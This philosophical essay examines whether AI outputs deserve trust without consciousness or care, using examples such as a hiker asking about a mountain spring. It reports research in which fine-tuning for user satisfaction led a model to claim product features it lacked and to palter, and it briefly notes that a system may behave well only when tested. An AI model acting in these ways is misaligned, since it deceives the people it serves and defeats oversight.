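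People gain knowledge from instruments on the same terms. Sanford Goldberg, whose argument Freiman and Miller discuss, says that your reliance on a thermometer is only as good as your own reasons for trusting it, such as its record or what you know of the manufacturer. If Sam reads 38.2 degrees on a thermometer, he alone is responsible for believing that his daughter has a fever. If Penny tells him that the clinic is open, she shares responsibility for his belief. Freiman and Miller object that some human speakers are like instruments in this respect. A boy who brings a policeman the message that his wife is well is responsible for delivering it accurately, but not for whether it is true. This objection blurs Goldberg's distinction between people and instruments, but Sam can still learn from the thermometer and the policeman can still learn from the boy.

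*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends a more demanding standard. It grants that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist criteria for knowledge, but argues that passing on knowledge depends on internalist criteria, which require a rational justification from the knower's own point of view, and that chatbots fail these. Perhaps chatbots therefore know nothing, but Sam can still justify his belief about the fever by citing the thermometer's record, even though the thermometer knows nothing. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) maintains that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This is too strong as a condition on justified belief, though it would be a good rule for deciding whom to blame. If the thermometer's maker went bankrupt and nobody took responsibility for its readings any longer, Sam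 could check it against two others and keep using it.

The hiker has no such record of the system's answers about mountain springs, and a good record at other tasks would not be enough. If she learned that the system had correctly classified 98 of 100 similar springs that a laboratory later tested, she would have good reason to believe its reply, even if it did not intend to tell her anything.

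## Consciousness and its role in knowledge

A hiker who knows that a system has classified 98 of 100 springs correctly has a reason to believe its classification of the next one. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have a reason to believe anything. On their view, a system that is not conscious would know nothing about springs, however often it was right. But the hiker is conscious, so their arguments undermine her belief only if they show that she cannot learn from a system that lacks consciousness.

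### Whether only experience justifies belief

The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that phenomenal consciousness is the basis of all justified belief. His main example is blindsight, in which many patients can reliably guess whether an X or an O is in the area where they see nothing. Smithies, in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, denies that the unconscious information behind these guesses justifies a belief about the letter:

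1. Patients form no belief about the letter until they learn that their guesses are reliable.
2. It is entirely rational of them to hold back.
3. If the unconscious information justified a belief, holding back would be less than fully rational.
4. Therefore, the unconscious information does not justify a belief.

The patients also lack access consciousness of the letter. To find out which lack matters, Smithies, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, considers Block's imagined patient, who forms confident beliefs about the blind area without prompting. This patient has access to the information but still does not experience the letter. Smithies thinks the patient's beliefs are no better justified than the hunches of a clairvoyant who is always right but has no reason to think so. He concludes that a perception justifies a belief only if it is an experience. People are not conscious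 of most of their beliefs at any given moment, but in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* Smithies allows that such beliefs can justify others, because anyone who holds one is disposed to make a conscious judgment when the question comes up.

Howell, in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, a review of Smithies's book of the same name, objects that blindsight patients lack more than experience. A being without experience could have states that play the same part in its reasoning as experience plays in ours, such as marking the difference between perceiving a letter and imagining one. Howell asks why such states could not justify beliefs. This is a good objection to the argument from blindsight, because Smithies's patients gain one ability at a time and never come to function just as we do. Smithies does deny that even an exact functional copy of a person would have justified beliefs. But to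 defend this claim, he needs general principles about justification and an intuition that Howell shares but thinks we should doubt.

Suppose Smithies is right all the same. He accepts that patients can come to know what is in the blind area from their own track record. A patient can reason that she is inclined to guess X, that her guesses are generally right, and that there is therefore probably an X. The hiker can likewise infer from the system's reply and its track record that the spring is probably safe. The hiker is conscious, as Smithies requires of the person who draws the inference.

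His theory even counts against requiring the AI system to be conscious, since he holds that justification depends only on the believer's own mental states. Two hikers with the same experiences and beliefs are equally justified, even if one read a reply from a conscious system and the other read a reply from an unconscious one.

Jordan, in *(How) Does Artificial Intelligence Think?*, accepts that machines contribute to our knowledge but denies that they know anything themselves. Jordan holds that a machine that calculates the time of sunrise does not know it, because the machine lacks consciousness. According to *Can AI Know?*, anyone who rejects machine knowledge for this reason must add experience to the traditional conception of knowledge.

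### Grasping a reason

A student can go through every step of a proof, know on good authority that the conclusion follows, and still not see how. Then, on one more reading, she sees it. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, says that she now grasps what she previously only believed, and argues that grasping is an experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

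1. People can believe something, and draw inferences from it as well as anyone, without grasping it.
2. So grasping is neither belief nor skill at inference.
3. People tend to grasp something when they come to have an experience that presents it.
4. The best explanation is that grasping something is having an experience with that content.
5. Therefore, a system without experience grasps nothing.

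Bourget supports premise 1 with examples about size and colour. Anyone can infer from the sun's volume, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, that it would make a bad tennis ball. But Bourget thinks nothing in his mind would be different if the exponent were 19. It helps him more to picture an apple seed next to a basketball, which differ in size about as much as the earth and the sun. Similarly, a person who sees no colours could learn to draw more inferences about them than a sighted person and still not grasp what red is.

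The theory fits these examples better than it fits the proof. Bourget admits that the role of experience is less clear there, though he thinks something in experience changes when we see how the parts fit together. A student who finally sees how a proof works can usually also do something new, such as adapt it to another problem, and perhaps grasping the proof is just having that ability. Bourget objects that every proposition has infinitely many consequences, so a finite brain can draw only a vanishing share of them. But teachers can find out whether a student has grasped a proof by asking a few well-chosen questions.

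Even if grasping is an experience, the reader needs to do the grasping herself. Bourget also separates grasping from truth and justification. Someone who grasps Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would still have grasped it if it turned out to be false. So a proof can be wrong even if its producer grasped it.

### Where thoughts get their content

A more radical view, called phenomenal intentionality, is that thoughts are about things only because of experience. It could support the thesis in this way:

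1. A mental state is about something only if its content comes from experience.
2. A system without experience has no states with such content.
3. Therefore, none of its states is about anything.
4. A text can inform readers only if some state of its producer is about what the text describes.
5. Therefore, a text from a system without experience cannot inform readers.

Premise 1 is controversial because cognitive scientists explain vision and grammar by appealing to representations that never become conscious, such as those the brain uses in the early stages of working out an object's shape. Smithies accepts that these are representations, and claims only that the kind that can justify beliefs has its source in experience. Supporters of the radical view could answer that the brain's unconscious states have only derived intentionality, as a map does.

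But that answer makes premise 4 less plausible. If a map can inform walkers even though it has only derived intentionality, the system's reply about the spring can inform them too. Phenomenal intentionality is therefore a theory about whether the producer thinks. Its defenders would need a separate argument to show that readers cannot learn from a producer that doesn't think.

### What people do without awareness

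People get many things right without being aware of how. *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists in The Transmitter, gives examples. Professional baseball players can often use small movements the pitcher makes just before releasing the ball to tell what kind of pitch is coming, but many cannot say what they noticed. Some blindsight patients can identify the emotion on a face better than chance, although they report seeing no face. Block makes the broader claim that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously.

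Ordinary inference also depends on much that people are not conscious of. In an example from Smithies, someone sees wet streets and concludes that it has been raining. The conclusion is reasonable only given countless background beliefs about what else might wet a street, and nobody could bring them all to mind. People also know things for which they have forgotten the evidence, as many have for the fact that Henry VIII had six wives.

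People get correct answers in arithmetic even though, Bourget concludes, they mostly apply rules to symbols and so imitate a thinker who really grasped large numbers. He points out that 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but the same equation in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. If people worked with the numbers themselves, he argues, both should be equally obvious.

These examples show that people can reach correct answers by steps they do not experience. But the baseball players are awake and have presumably practised for years with full attention, so the examples do not show that a being with no experience at all could do the same. Programs such as BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's third law, are better evidence that it could, because hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

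Blindsight helps separate two questions that Smithies's critics and defenders sometimes conflate: what a patient is justified in believing and what others can learn from her. Suppose a blindsight patient guesses letters correctly 90 times out of 100. A nurse who knows this record but cannot see the letter should be about 90 percent confident in the patient's next guess. If another patient has blurred but conscious vision in the same area and is right only 70 times out of 100, the nurse should rely on the first patient's guess over hers. This holds even though the patient with blurred vision may be the only one with a justified belief of her own before either learns her record.

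### If nobody can tell which systems are conscious

A requirement of consciousness would also be very hard to apply. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, imagines a "Challenger-AI", which works on the same principles as current systems but has every feature that leading theories treat as a sign of consciousness. His argument is short:

1. Nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, one that shows why some processes come with experience and others do not.
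2. Without a deep explanation, nobody can justify a verdict on whether a Challenger-AI is conscious.
3. Therefore, nobody can justify such a verdict.

He illustrates premise 2 with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. Experiments on people support the theory, but they do not show whether broadcasting is enough for consciousness by itself or only in a living organism. McClelland calls this limit an epistemic wall. It also applies to the view that consciousness must be biological, because evidence about how organisms produce consciousness does not show that machines cannot produce it in some other way. The limit does not prevent us from concluding that chimpanzees are conscious, since they are organisms like us. McClelland thinks science may one day overcome it, but sees no good reason to expect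 this.

McClelland does not extend his agnosticism to the language models of 2024, and considers it appropriate to deny that they are conscious. He reasons that the way they learn to write explains their humanlike statements without any need for experience. This removes a reason to think they are conscious but is not evidence that they aren't, and McClelland concedes that nobody can prove they aren't. Schwitzgebel is more cautious. He lists ten features that consciousness might require, including unity and awareness of one's own experiences, and argues that nobody knows which of these it requires, or will know soon.

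Trusting an AI system's outputs does not seem to require that the system be conscious. If it did, and McClelland is right to deny consciousness to language models, then nobody should rely on anything the models produce, including proofs that readers have checked. If Schwitzgebel is right instead, or if somebody builds a Challenger-AI, then nobody could tell whether any of the system's outputs deserves trust. But biologists can count how many of a model's proteins bind, and a hiker can learn how many springs a system has classified correctly, so they seem able to tell which outputs are worth relying on.

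A defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that a condition may apply even when people cannot check whether it is met. A banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, even when shopkeepers cannot tell a good forgery from the real thing. Perhaps trust is likewise warranted only when the producer is conscious, and people cannot know when that is.

The distinction is sound, so undecidability alone cannot refute the requirement. But a shopkeeper has a reason to care where a banknote came from, because the bank will refuse a forgery. If two systems are equally reliable but only one is conscious, the defender has to hold that the hiker is right to rely on the conscious one and wrong to rely on the other, even though her risk of falling ill is the same with both. An undetected fault that made one system less accurate would be different, because it would increase that risk.

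The defender can't use Smithies's theory here either. As Howell explains, Smithies holds that you have justification for a belief if and only if you have justification for believing that you have that justification. Smithies thinks that nobody could be justified in believing "the spring is safe, and it's an open question whether I have justification to believe that". If the hiker's justification depended on whether the system was conscious, and she had no way to find out, it would be an open question for her whether she had justification to believe the spring is safe.

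### Pains, tastes and judgments of value

Some claims depend on experience for their evidence. The usual example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned everything about colour from books. In Bourget's version, she cannot even imagine colours. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but does not grasp this until she leaves the room and sees one. Bourget quotes Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge of them could not help him understand their true nature. An AI system without experience would be in Mary's position with every colour, pain and taste.

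It is less clear what readers would lose if an AI system were not conscious. Suppose someone asks what durian, a strong-smelling fruit, tastes like. A friend who has eaten it might say that it tastes of custard and onions. A language model might produce the same words, because people who have eaten durian have written them. Either way, the listener does not come to know the taste as the friend does, because words cannot convey that. The listener can still learn from either source that most people find durian sweet.

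The friend has an advantage with a dish that nobody has tasted yet, because she can try it, while the model can only predict from other dishes, as IBM's Chef Watson did. A doctor likewise has to ask a patient where it hurts, because the patient has the evidence. But experience can mislead. Berger, in *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, describes dental patients who report pain although the nerves there are dead or anaesthetised, apparently because anxiety makes them mistake the drill's vibration for pain.

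Judgments of beauty may need experience as well. The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that people must base judgments of aesthetic value on first-hand experience of the object. If he was right, someone who has never heard a string quartet cannot properly judge it beautiful on the word of either a machine or a critic. A critic who has heard the piece can still suggest what to listen for, and the listener can try out a machine's suggestions in the same way.

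Moral judgments are the hardest of these cases because there is no agreed test for them. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget describes Annie, a kind woman who knows in detail how cattle live and die but still buys meat. When she visits a slaughterhouse, she learns no new general facts, but she grasps what she already knew for the first time and decides to become a vegetarian. If Bourget's explanation of her change of mind is correct, experience can affect how much weight a person gives to suffering. A system that had never suffered might give it the wrong weight, and readers could not detect the error by counting successes, as they can with proteins.

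This is a real reason for caution, though experience can distort moral judgment too. Bourget himself observes that pictures of a few people in need move donors more than statistics about millions. Someone who asks a machine which of two hardships is worse should therefore want to know its reasons and what people who have lived through each hardship report. A system can pass on these reports without having had the experiences itself, as long as somebody has had them.

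### Reports about a system's own mind

A system's statement that it is enjoying a conversation differs from all of these, because it is true only if the system has experiences. Petruzella argues that people who rely on chatbots for information about other subjects apply a double standard to such statements. They dismiss "I find this problem interesting" as a product of training, although the chatbot also learned what it knows about history from human text. They tend to accept denials such as "I don't have feelings" at face value, although training shapes denials as much as affirmations. They also take some self-reports seriously, such as a system's report that it is unsure of an answer. Petruzella suspects that people reject the self-reports that would, if believed, create obligations towards the machine.

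He thinks the strongest reply is that the two kinds of statement have different support. Historians worked out the date of the Battle of Hastings from evidence, and the model learned it from text based on their work. The date is 1066 no matter who reports it. The same body of text also describes human feelings, but a human author's interest in a problem is not evidence that the model is interested. Readers can also look up the date, but they have no comparable way to check whether the model is interested.

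Petruzella answers that people accept one another's reports of pain without any such chain of evidence. His opponent can say that other people have bodies and brains like ours, so we can reasonably suppose that their reports have similar causes. Petruzella grants that this has force, but points out that people are much less confident about insects, which are also biological. He asks which similarities matter, and whether a machine could have them.

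That is a fair question, and on McClelland's view nobody can yet answer it. But the reply still rebuts much of the charge, because people distinguish among self-reports by whether they can check them. If a system reports that it is 80 percent sure of each of 1,000 answers, anyone with the correct answers can count whether about 800 are right. Nobody can make such a count for reports of interest or pain. Petruzella mentions early research that found internal states correlated with models' self-reports. More work of this kind could show that a report corresponds to something in the system, but not that the system feels it. Petruzella would object to a sceptic who kept raising the standard of proof in order to conclude that machines feel nothing. McClelland, as an agnostic, concludes neither that a Challenger-AI feels something nor that it feels nothing.

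Petruzella is right about denials. Suppose that developers train a system to deny having experiences in 95 percent of conversations, and that the training would have worked equally well whether or not the system had any. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so a denial should not change anyone's mind. Nor should the rare affirmation, whose ratio is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. Human denials are not always correct either. Petruzella cites patients with depersonalisation disorder, who report feeling like automatons and lacking a genuine inner life although they plainly continue to have experiences.

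Petruzella is less convincing when he turns to an actual report. In a conversation about philosophy, Claude Opus 4.5 described "something that feels like caring how this goes", and then listed three possible causes: imitation of human text, dispositions from training, and its architecture. Petruzella thinks a simple appeal to training does not obviously predict such specific uncertainty. But philosophers have written at length about these possibilities, and a model that has learned from their work could well reproduce the distinctions.

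Even for statements about a system's own experiences, it would be a mistake to trust only conscious systems. A system's statement that it has no experiences is true only if the system is not conscious, so anyone who followed that rule would reject every true denial.

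## Caring about the truth and about the listener

A conscious being may not care whether the hiker falls ill. A guest at the hut might tell her without thinking that the spring is safe, so that he can get back to his book. According to the third version of the thesis, an output deserves trust only if its producer cares about the truth or about the reader, so neither his answer nor an indifferent machine's deserves trust. Everyday experience supports this version more than the other two, since people who care about getting something right tend to take more trouble over it.

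The best-known version of the complaint comes from the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Later writers have built on this remark. Almotahari (2025), for example, argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models cannot assert anything.

### What a translator has to understand

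Haugeland asked what a computer would need to understand ordinary English. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, he thought that nobody can understand a sentence by adding up the meanings of its words, and he gave several reasons. Some sentences require background knowledge. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a listener has to know enough about raincoats to see that "it" means the raincoat, not the bathtub. Other sentences make sense only to someone who follows the whole scene. In one of his stories, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then breaks loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud to have put it back.

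Haugeland's last reason concerns the listener's own self. A friend of his had a white rat that followed her around. When a dog frightened it, it ran up inside her trouser leg, where she could have killed it by taking a step. She "very sheepishly" lowered her jeans in front of passers-by, who applauded when the rat came out. A German translator has to choose among words for "sheepish" that suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness. Haugeland held that only someone who appreciates the embarrassment can choose correctly, and that this requires having a self that matters to one.

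This was a reasonable prediction in 1979, but it has not held for current language models. They can translate such a story and choose a word like *verlegen*, which means embarrassed, because they have learned from a vast number of stories about embarrassed people. Haugeland's supporters could reply that the models must have a sense of self, but they are more likely to say that a correct translation does not prove understanding. That is hard to reconcile with Haugeland's own test, which was whether a candidate can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. And even if a translator can get every word right without understanding the story, a German reader can still rely on the translation.

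Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends a deeper version of the view by reading Haugeland through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger thought that people first meet things as useful or in the way, and only later as objects with properties. A hammer, for example, can be too heavy only for someone with something to do, such as hanging a door. Lemelin takes "giving a damn" to mean caring about a world in this way and being able to take responsibility, and holds that nothing can understand language without it. Lemelin accepts a "transformative" theory, on which care changes what all the other abilities are, and rejects "additive" theories, on which engineers could add care to a system that already understood a good deal.

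This view is about what understanding is, so evidence about translation cannot refute it. But readers lose nothing when an AI system lacks care unless care changes the outputs they rely on. If it does, someone should be able to say which outputs it changes.

### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the skill at calculation that computers already have, from judgment. The University of Toronto, where he taught, describes judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A program that labels a photograph as a cat is reckoning. Schrier's review of the book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, gives the example of someone with judgment who might refuse to apply the label because the cat would then end up on the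 dinner menu, even knowing that the refusal would upset the host.

Smith thought that a system can take something to be an object in the world only if it can be wrong about it and being wrong matters to it. An animal that misjudges its surroundings may die, and Smith believed that such consequences test its picture of the world. As Schrier puts it, machines may have enough brains for judgment but lack a body to suffer the consequences. Smith did not think this ruled out artificial judgment in principle, but he saw no existing approach that would lead to it.

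In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, her tribute to Smith after his death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and predicting protein structures as reckoning. By that standard, the protein designs and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are reckoning too. Smith's distinction therefore does not support the claim that readers should trust only producers who care. His narrower fear was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment.

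Mitchell illustrates those situations with a children's book that a group of AI researchers had used to make a similar point. Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms with names like "The Carrot Room", he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The hiker's question about the water belongs in one of the rooms if a laboratory has tested a hundred similar springs. Whether she should set out at all, with a sore knee and clouds building over the pass, is closer to "Everything Else". She has good reason to be careful with a machine's advice on that second question, but indifference is only one possible cause of bad advice, since a caring friend who had never been in the mountains might also advise her badly.

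### Speech without concern for truth

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) offers another reason to distrust a speaker who doesn't care. Frankfurt discusses a story in which Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she did not know how a run-over dog feels. She did feel bad, so she had not lied, but on Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that she was not even trying to describe her feeling accurately.

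Frankfurt calls this kind of speech "bullshit" and says its essence is indifference to how things really are. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter attends to something else, such as seeming well informed, and hides the fact that truth doesn't guide what he says. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater threat to truth than lying, partly because people who indulge in it may lose the habit of paying attention to the facts.

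Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and differ only in how it was made. According to the magazine Prospect, the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 2002 that a definition of bullshit should concern the product, not the process. Both notions are useful, but Frankfurt's concerns only how a statement was produced, so a reader still has to find out whether the statement is true.

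In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that the output of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is bullshit by Frankfurt's standard. They reasoned that if the chatbot has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and that if it does have them, its design suggests that it aims to produce text that resembles human writing, not to tell the truth. They concluded that in both cases it is indifferent to whether its statements are true, even when they are. They called speech that is merely indifferent to truth "soft" bullshit, and reserved "hard" bullshit for speech that also misleads people about the speaker's motives (Liang, Hu and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit*, 2025).

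The first half of the argument requires only a very minimal kind of indifference, which rocks also have. Hicks and his co-authors noticed this and answered that rocks, unlike chatbots, do not produce text that looks like statements of fact. That is a good reason to apply the word to chatbots and not to rocks, but it doesn't show whether this kind of indifference makes a source unreliable.

### From "indifferent" to "untrustworthy"

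Indifference alone does not make a source untrustworthy. A pocket calculator cares about nothing, yet shopkeepers rely on it all day. Most people doubt that their calculators think, as *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* remarks, but everyone says that they add and divide. Parents likewise rely on thermometers, which don't care whether a child has a fever.

Human bullshitters are unreliable because they don't pay attention to the facts, and little else usually keeps a person's statements accurate. In a thermometer, the expansion of a liquid or the resistance of a sensor connects the reading to the temperature without any need for attention. So it matters whether anything connects a source's statements to the facts, and concern for the truth is only one such connection.

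Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, overlooks this possibility, though his examples are helpful. He writes of language models that "There's nothing there to do the caring." He imagines a friend who likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he claims three hours, you can infer that he slept longer, but you could infer nothing if he had no idea how long he slept and just picked a low number. Landes concludes that people can learn from bullshit only where they can check it themselves. For example, a bored museum visitor might remark, to seem clever, that the village in Monet's haystack paintings shows both stasis and change, and his companion could look at the village and see that he was right.

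A source can lack all concern for truth and still have a regular connection to it, as a thermometer does. Anyone who knows the connection can use it, just as you can use the pattern in the false insomniac's lies. Landes is right about a friend who picks a number out of the air, because that number has no such connection to the truth.

A defender of the bullshit argument can answer that engineers designed calculators to give correct sums, whereas developers train chatbots to please. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this argument. It attributes the indifference to truth to the training process, in which human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and concludes that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes the model towards it. This argument is better than the one from missing feelings because researchers can test it by changing what the training rewards.

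### What happens when training rewards satisfaction

Liang and colleagues ran such a test in a simulated shop. A language model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after fine-tuning that rewarded it for immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of conversations in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

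| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before fine-tuning | Claimed it after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

From these figures, the likelihood ratio of the assistant's "yes" was 87.5 / 11.8, or about 7.4, before the fine-tuning and 97.8 / 67.9, or about 1.4, afterwards. A shopper who began with even odds that the product had the feature should have been 88 percent confident after a "yes" from the original model, but only 59 percent confident after one from the fine-tuned model, which customers were more satisfied with.

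To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with the probabilities it assigned when they gave it multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and let y be 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

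where r is the correlation between the two. The index is close to 0 if the model's claims follow its probabilities, and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it found probable would have a correlation near −1 and an index near 0, which agrees with Frankfurt's view that liars attend to the truth. The index rose by about 0.29 after fine-tuning. The model's probabilities still tracked the facts fairly well, but its claims had come loose from them.

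The experiment supports *The Polite Liar* on the effects of rewarding satisfaction. It also counts against the idea that the models' claims became unreliable because the models lacked a feeling. Their claims were much more reliable before fine-tuning than after, yet hardly anyone thinks the models cared about shoppers at first and then stopped. The models were small, and developers of commercial systems would probably combine the reward used here with others, so the effect may not be the same size in those systems.

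### What training for correctness changes

*The Polite Liar*'s description does not fit models that developers train on proofs with a proof assistant as the judge, because the proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, however pleasing. Most questions about mountain springs have no such check, and even a perfect check would not be enough if developers used it badly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models guess instead of answering "I don't know". Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing gives a higher average score than "I don't know" even when p is tiny. In May 2025 the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts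 it gave three different dates, all wrong.

By the same calculation, tests could discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model would do better to admit ignorance unless it was more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, because adding a few special tests for false statements would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

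Some errors would remain even if a model cared about the truth, because caring would not supply facts it lacks. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. An archivist who loves her work doesn't know the birthday of someone whose records she has never seen either, but she will probably admit that she doesn't know it.

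Training can reward models for admitting doubt, but it often rewards the opposite. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that even a test that gives partial credit for uncertainty scores "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor fabrications. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, and that their confidence on multiple-choice questions matches their accuracy reasonably well. A model may therefore have the information it needs to admit doubt but still guess, because training rewarded guessing more.

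Correct statements can also mislead. Liang and colleagues measured paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. After the fine-tuning, paltering harmed customers' choices more than any other kind of misleading talk they measured. A source that cared only about never saying anything false could still palter. To avoid it, a source has to consider what the listener is trying to find out.

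### Respect for the listener

Almotahari makes this the centre of his argument. He takes from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that conversation is a joint activity in which people fit what they say to a shared purpose. If you ask a stranger at a station whether he needs help, and walk off when he begins to explain where he wants to go, you have been rude and have also failed as a speaker. Almotahari gives the name "discursive respect" to a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account, and to act accordingly. His argument has six steps:

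1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases of assertion.
5. Only someone who can speak cooperatively is able to pass on knowledge in that way.
6. Therefore, present language models cannot make assertions.

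Almotahari supports step 2 indirectly. When two people work together and one shows the other respect, the other owes respect in return, or else is "mooching". You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk away in the middle of her sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, because if it had, you would have owed it respect in return. He suggests that only beings who can suffer from disrespect, for instance by being made to feel small, have a claim to respect.

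To support step 5, he points out that learning a speaker didn't care about your goal would normally undermine your reason to believe her. He thinks that in the best cases, people learn from one another because the speaker wants to get things right for the listener.

The argument uses two features of respect, and a speaker could have one without the other. One is the disposition to make what one says true, relevant and informative for the listener, and the other is a vulnerability that gives the speaker a claim to respect in return. The example of the browser tab shows at most that chatbots lack the vulnerability. But the disposition explains why a listener learns something, and a system that could not be hurt might still have it. Almotahari anticipates this reply and says that nothing would count as discursive respect without the claim to respect in return. He is free to use the term that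 way, but step 5 then becomes doubtful, since it is unclear why a listener's knowledge should depend on whether she could hurt the speaker's feelings.

Almotahari also concludes that a system that cannot aim at getting things right for a listener does not grasp what it is for an English sentence to be true. He compares it to someone who can sort final chess positions into wins and other results but does not know that players try to win. Such a person would not really have the concept of winning. His conclusion depends on step 2, so it has the same weakness.

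None of this means the hiker should ignore the machine. Almotahari allows that language models may convey knowledge the way reliable clocks or some animals' signals do. One objection is that very accurate text would give readers knowledge whether or not its producer respected them. He replies that this is compatible with his view, which concerns only how the knowledge reaches them. He also grants that people may often learn from uncooperative speakers when they have independent evidence that those speakers are reliable.

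### What people who care do unasked

The best practical argument for caring is that someone who cares will do useful things that nobody asked for. Suppose the hiker asks the warden whether the upper spring is safe to drink from. Its water is safe, but the spring dried up in August. A warden who only answers questions will say yes, and she will set off with an empty bottle. One who cares whether she gets over the pass will notice that she has asked the wrong question and tell her to fill the bottle at the hut. He will also mention, without being asked, that he hasn't walked the path since the storm. He may even have cleaned the pipe behind the hut, although no guest ever looks there.

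If a system has classified 98 of 100 springs correctly, its track record shows that it can answer one question well, but a hiker can't learn from that record whether the system would have mentioned that a spring was dry. People value caring advisers partly because they expect such advisers to cope with situations that no test included.

The warden's conduct can still be separated, at least conceptually, from what he feels. "Functional caring" here means a stable disposition to challenge a bad question, volunteer doubts and check work that no one observes, while "felt caring" means the experience of minding how things turn out. A system might have the first without the second. If it did, and its disposition were as stable as the warden's, it would also tell the hiker about the dry spring.

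Researchers can measure parts of functional caring. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. It volunteers a doubt about 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. That leaves 830 answers without a warning, of which 20 are wrong, so a reader who acts only on those has a 2.4 percent chance of acting on a wrong answer, instead of 10 percent. The reader gets this benefit whether the system worries about its mistakes or has merely learned, under a scoring rule like the one above, that confident mistakes are heavily penalized. Researchers could also slip questions with false assumptions into ordinary work and count how many the system catches.

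Stability is harder to establish. A system might behave well only when it appears to be under test, so tests may not show how it behaves when nobody checks its work. Defenders of felt caring can say that feeling keeps people's good conduct steady. A mother doesn't need a rule for each new danger to her child, because her fear for the child keeps her alert. People do have a reason to trust a caring person in untested situations more than a machine with the same record, since they have long experience of how human concern carries over to new situations.

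That reason is evidence about reliability, drawn from experience with people. Nobody has comparable experience with machines, so even if the hiker learned that one felt concern, she would not know whether it checked its answers. She can't observe the warden's feelings directly either, so she relies largely on what he does to judge that he cares. On Lemelin's transformative view, neither kind of caring could exist without the other, because nothing could have the full disposition without a real stake in the world. This may be true, but it would be a prediction about which machines engineers can build. If they built one without feelings that questioned, warned and checked as dependably as the warden does, the hiker would have no reason to trust its advice less.

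### How caring can mislead

Caring can also make people less accurate. In motivated reasoning, people accept weak evidence for what they hope is true and look hard for faults in evidence against it. Loyalty can lead a doctor to overlook a colleague's mistake, and affection can lead a friend to praise a bad novel. Both care, but about something other than whether what they say is correct.

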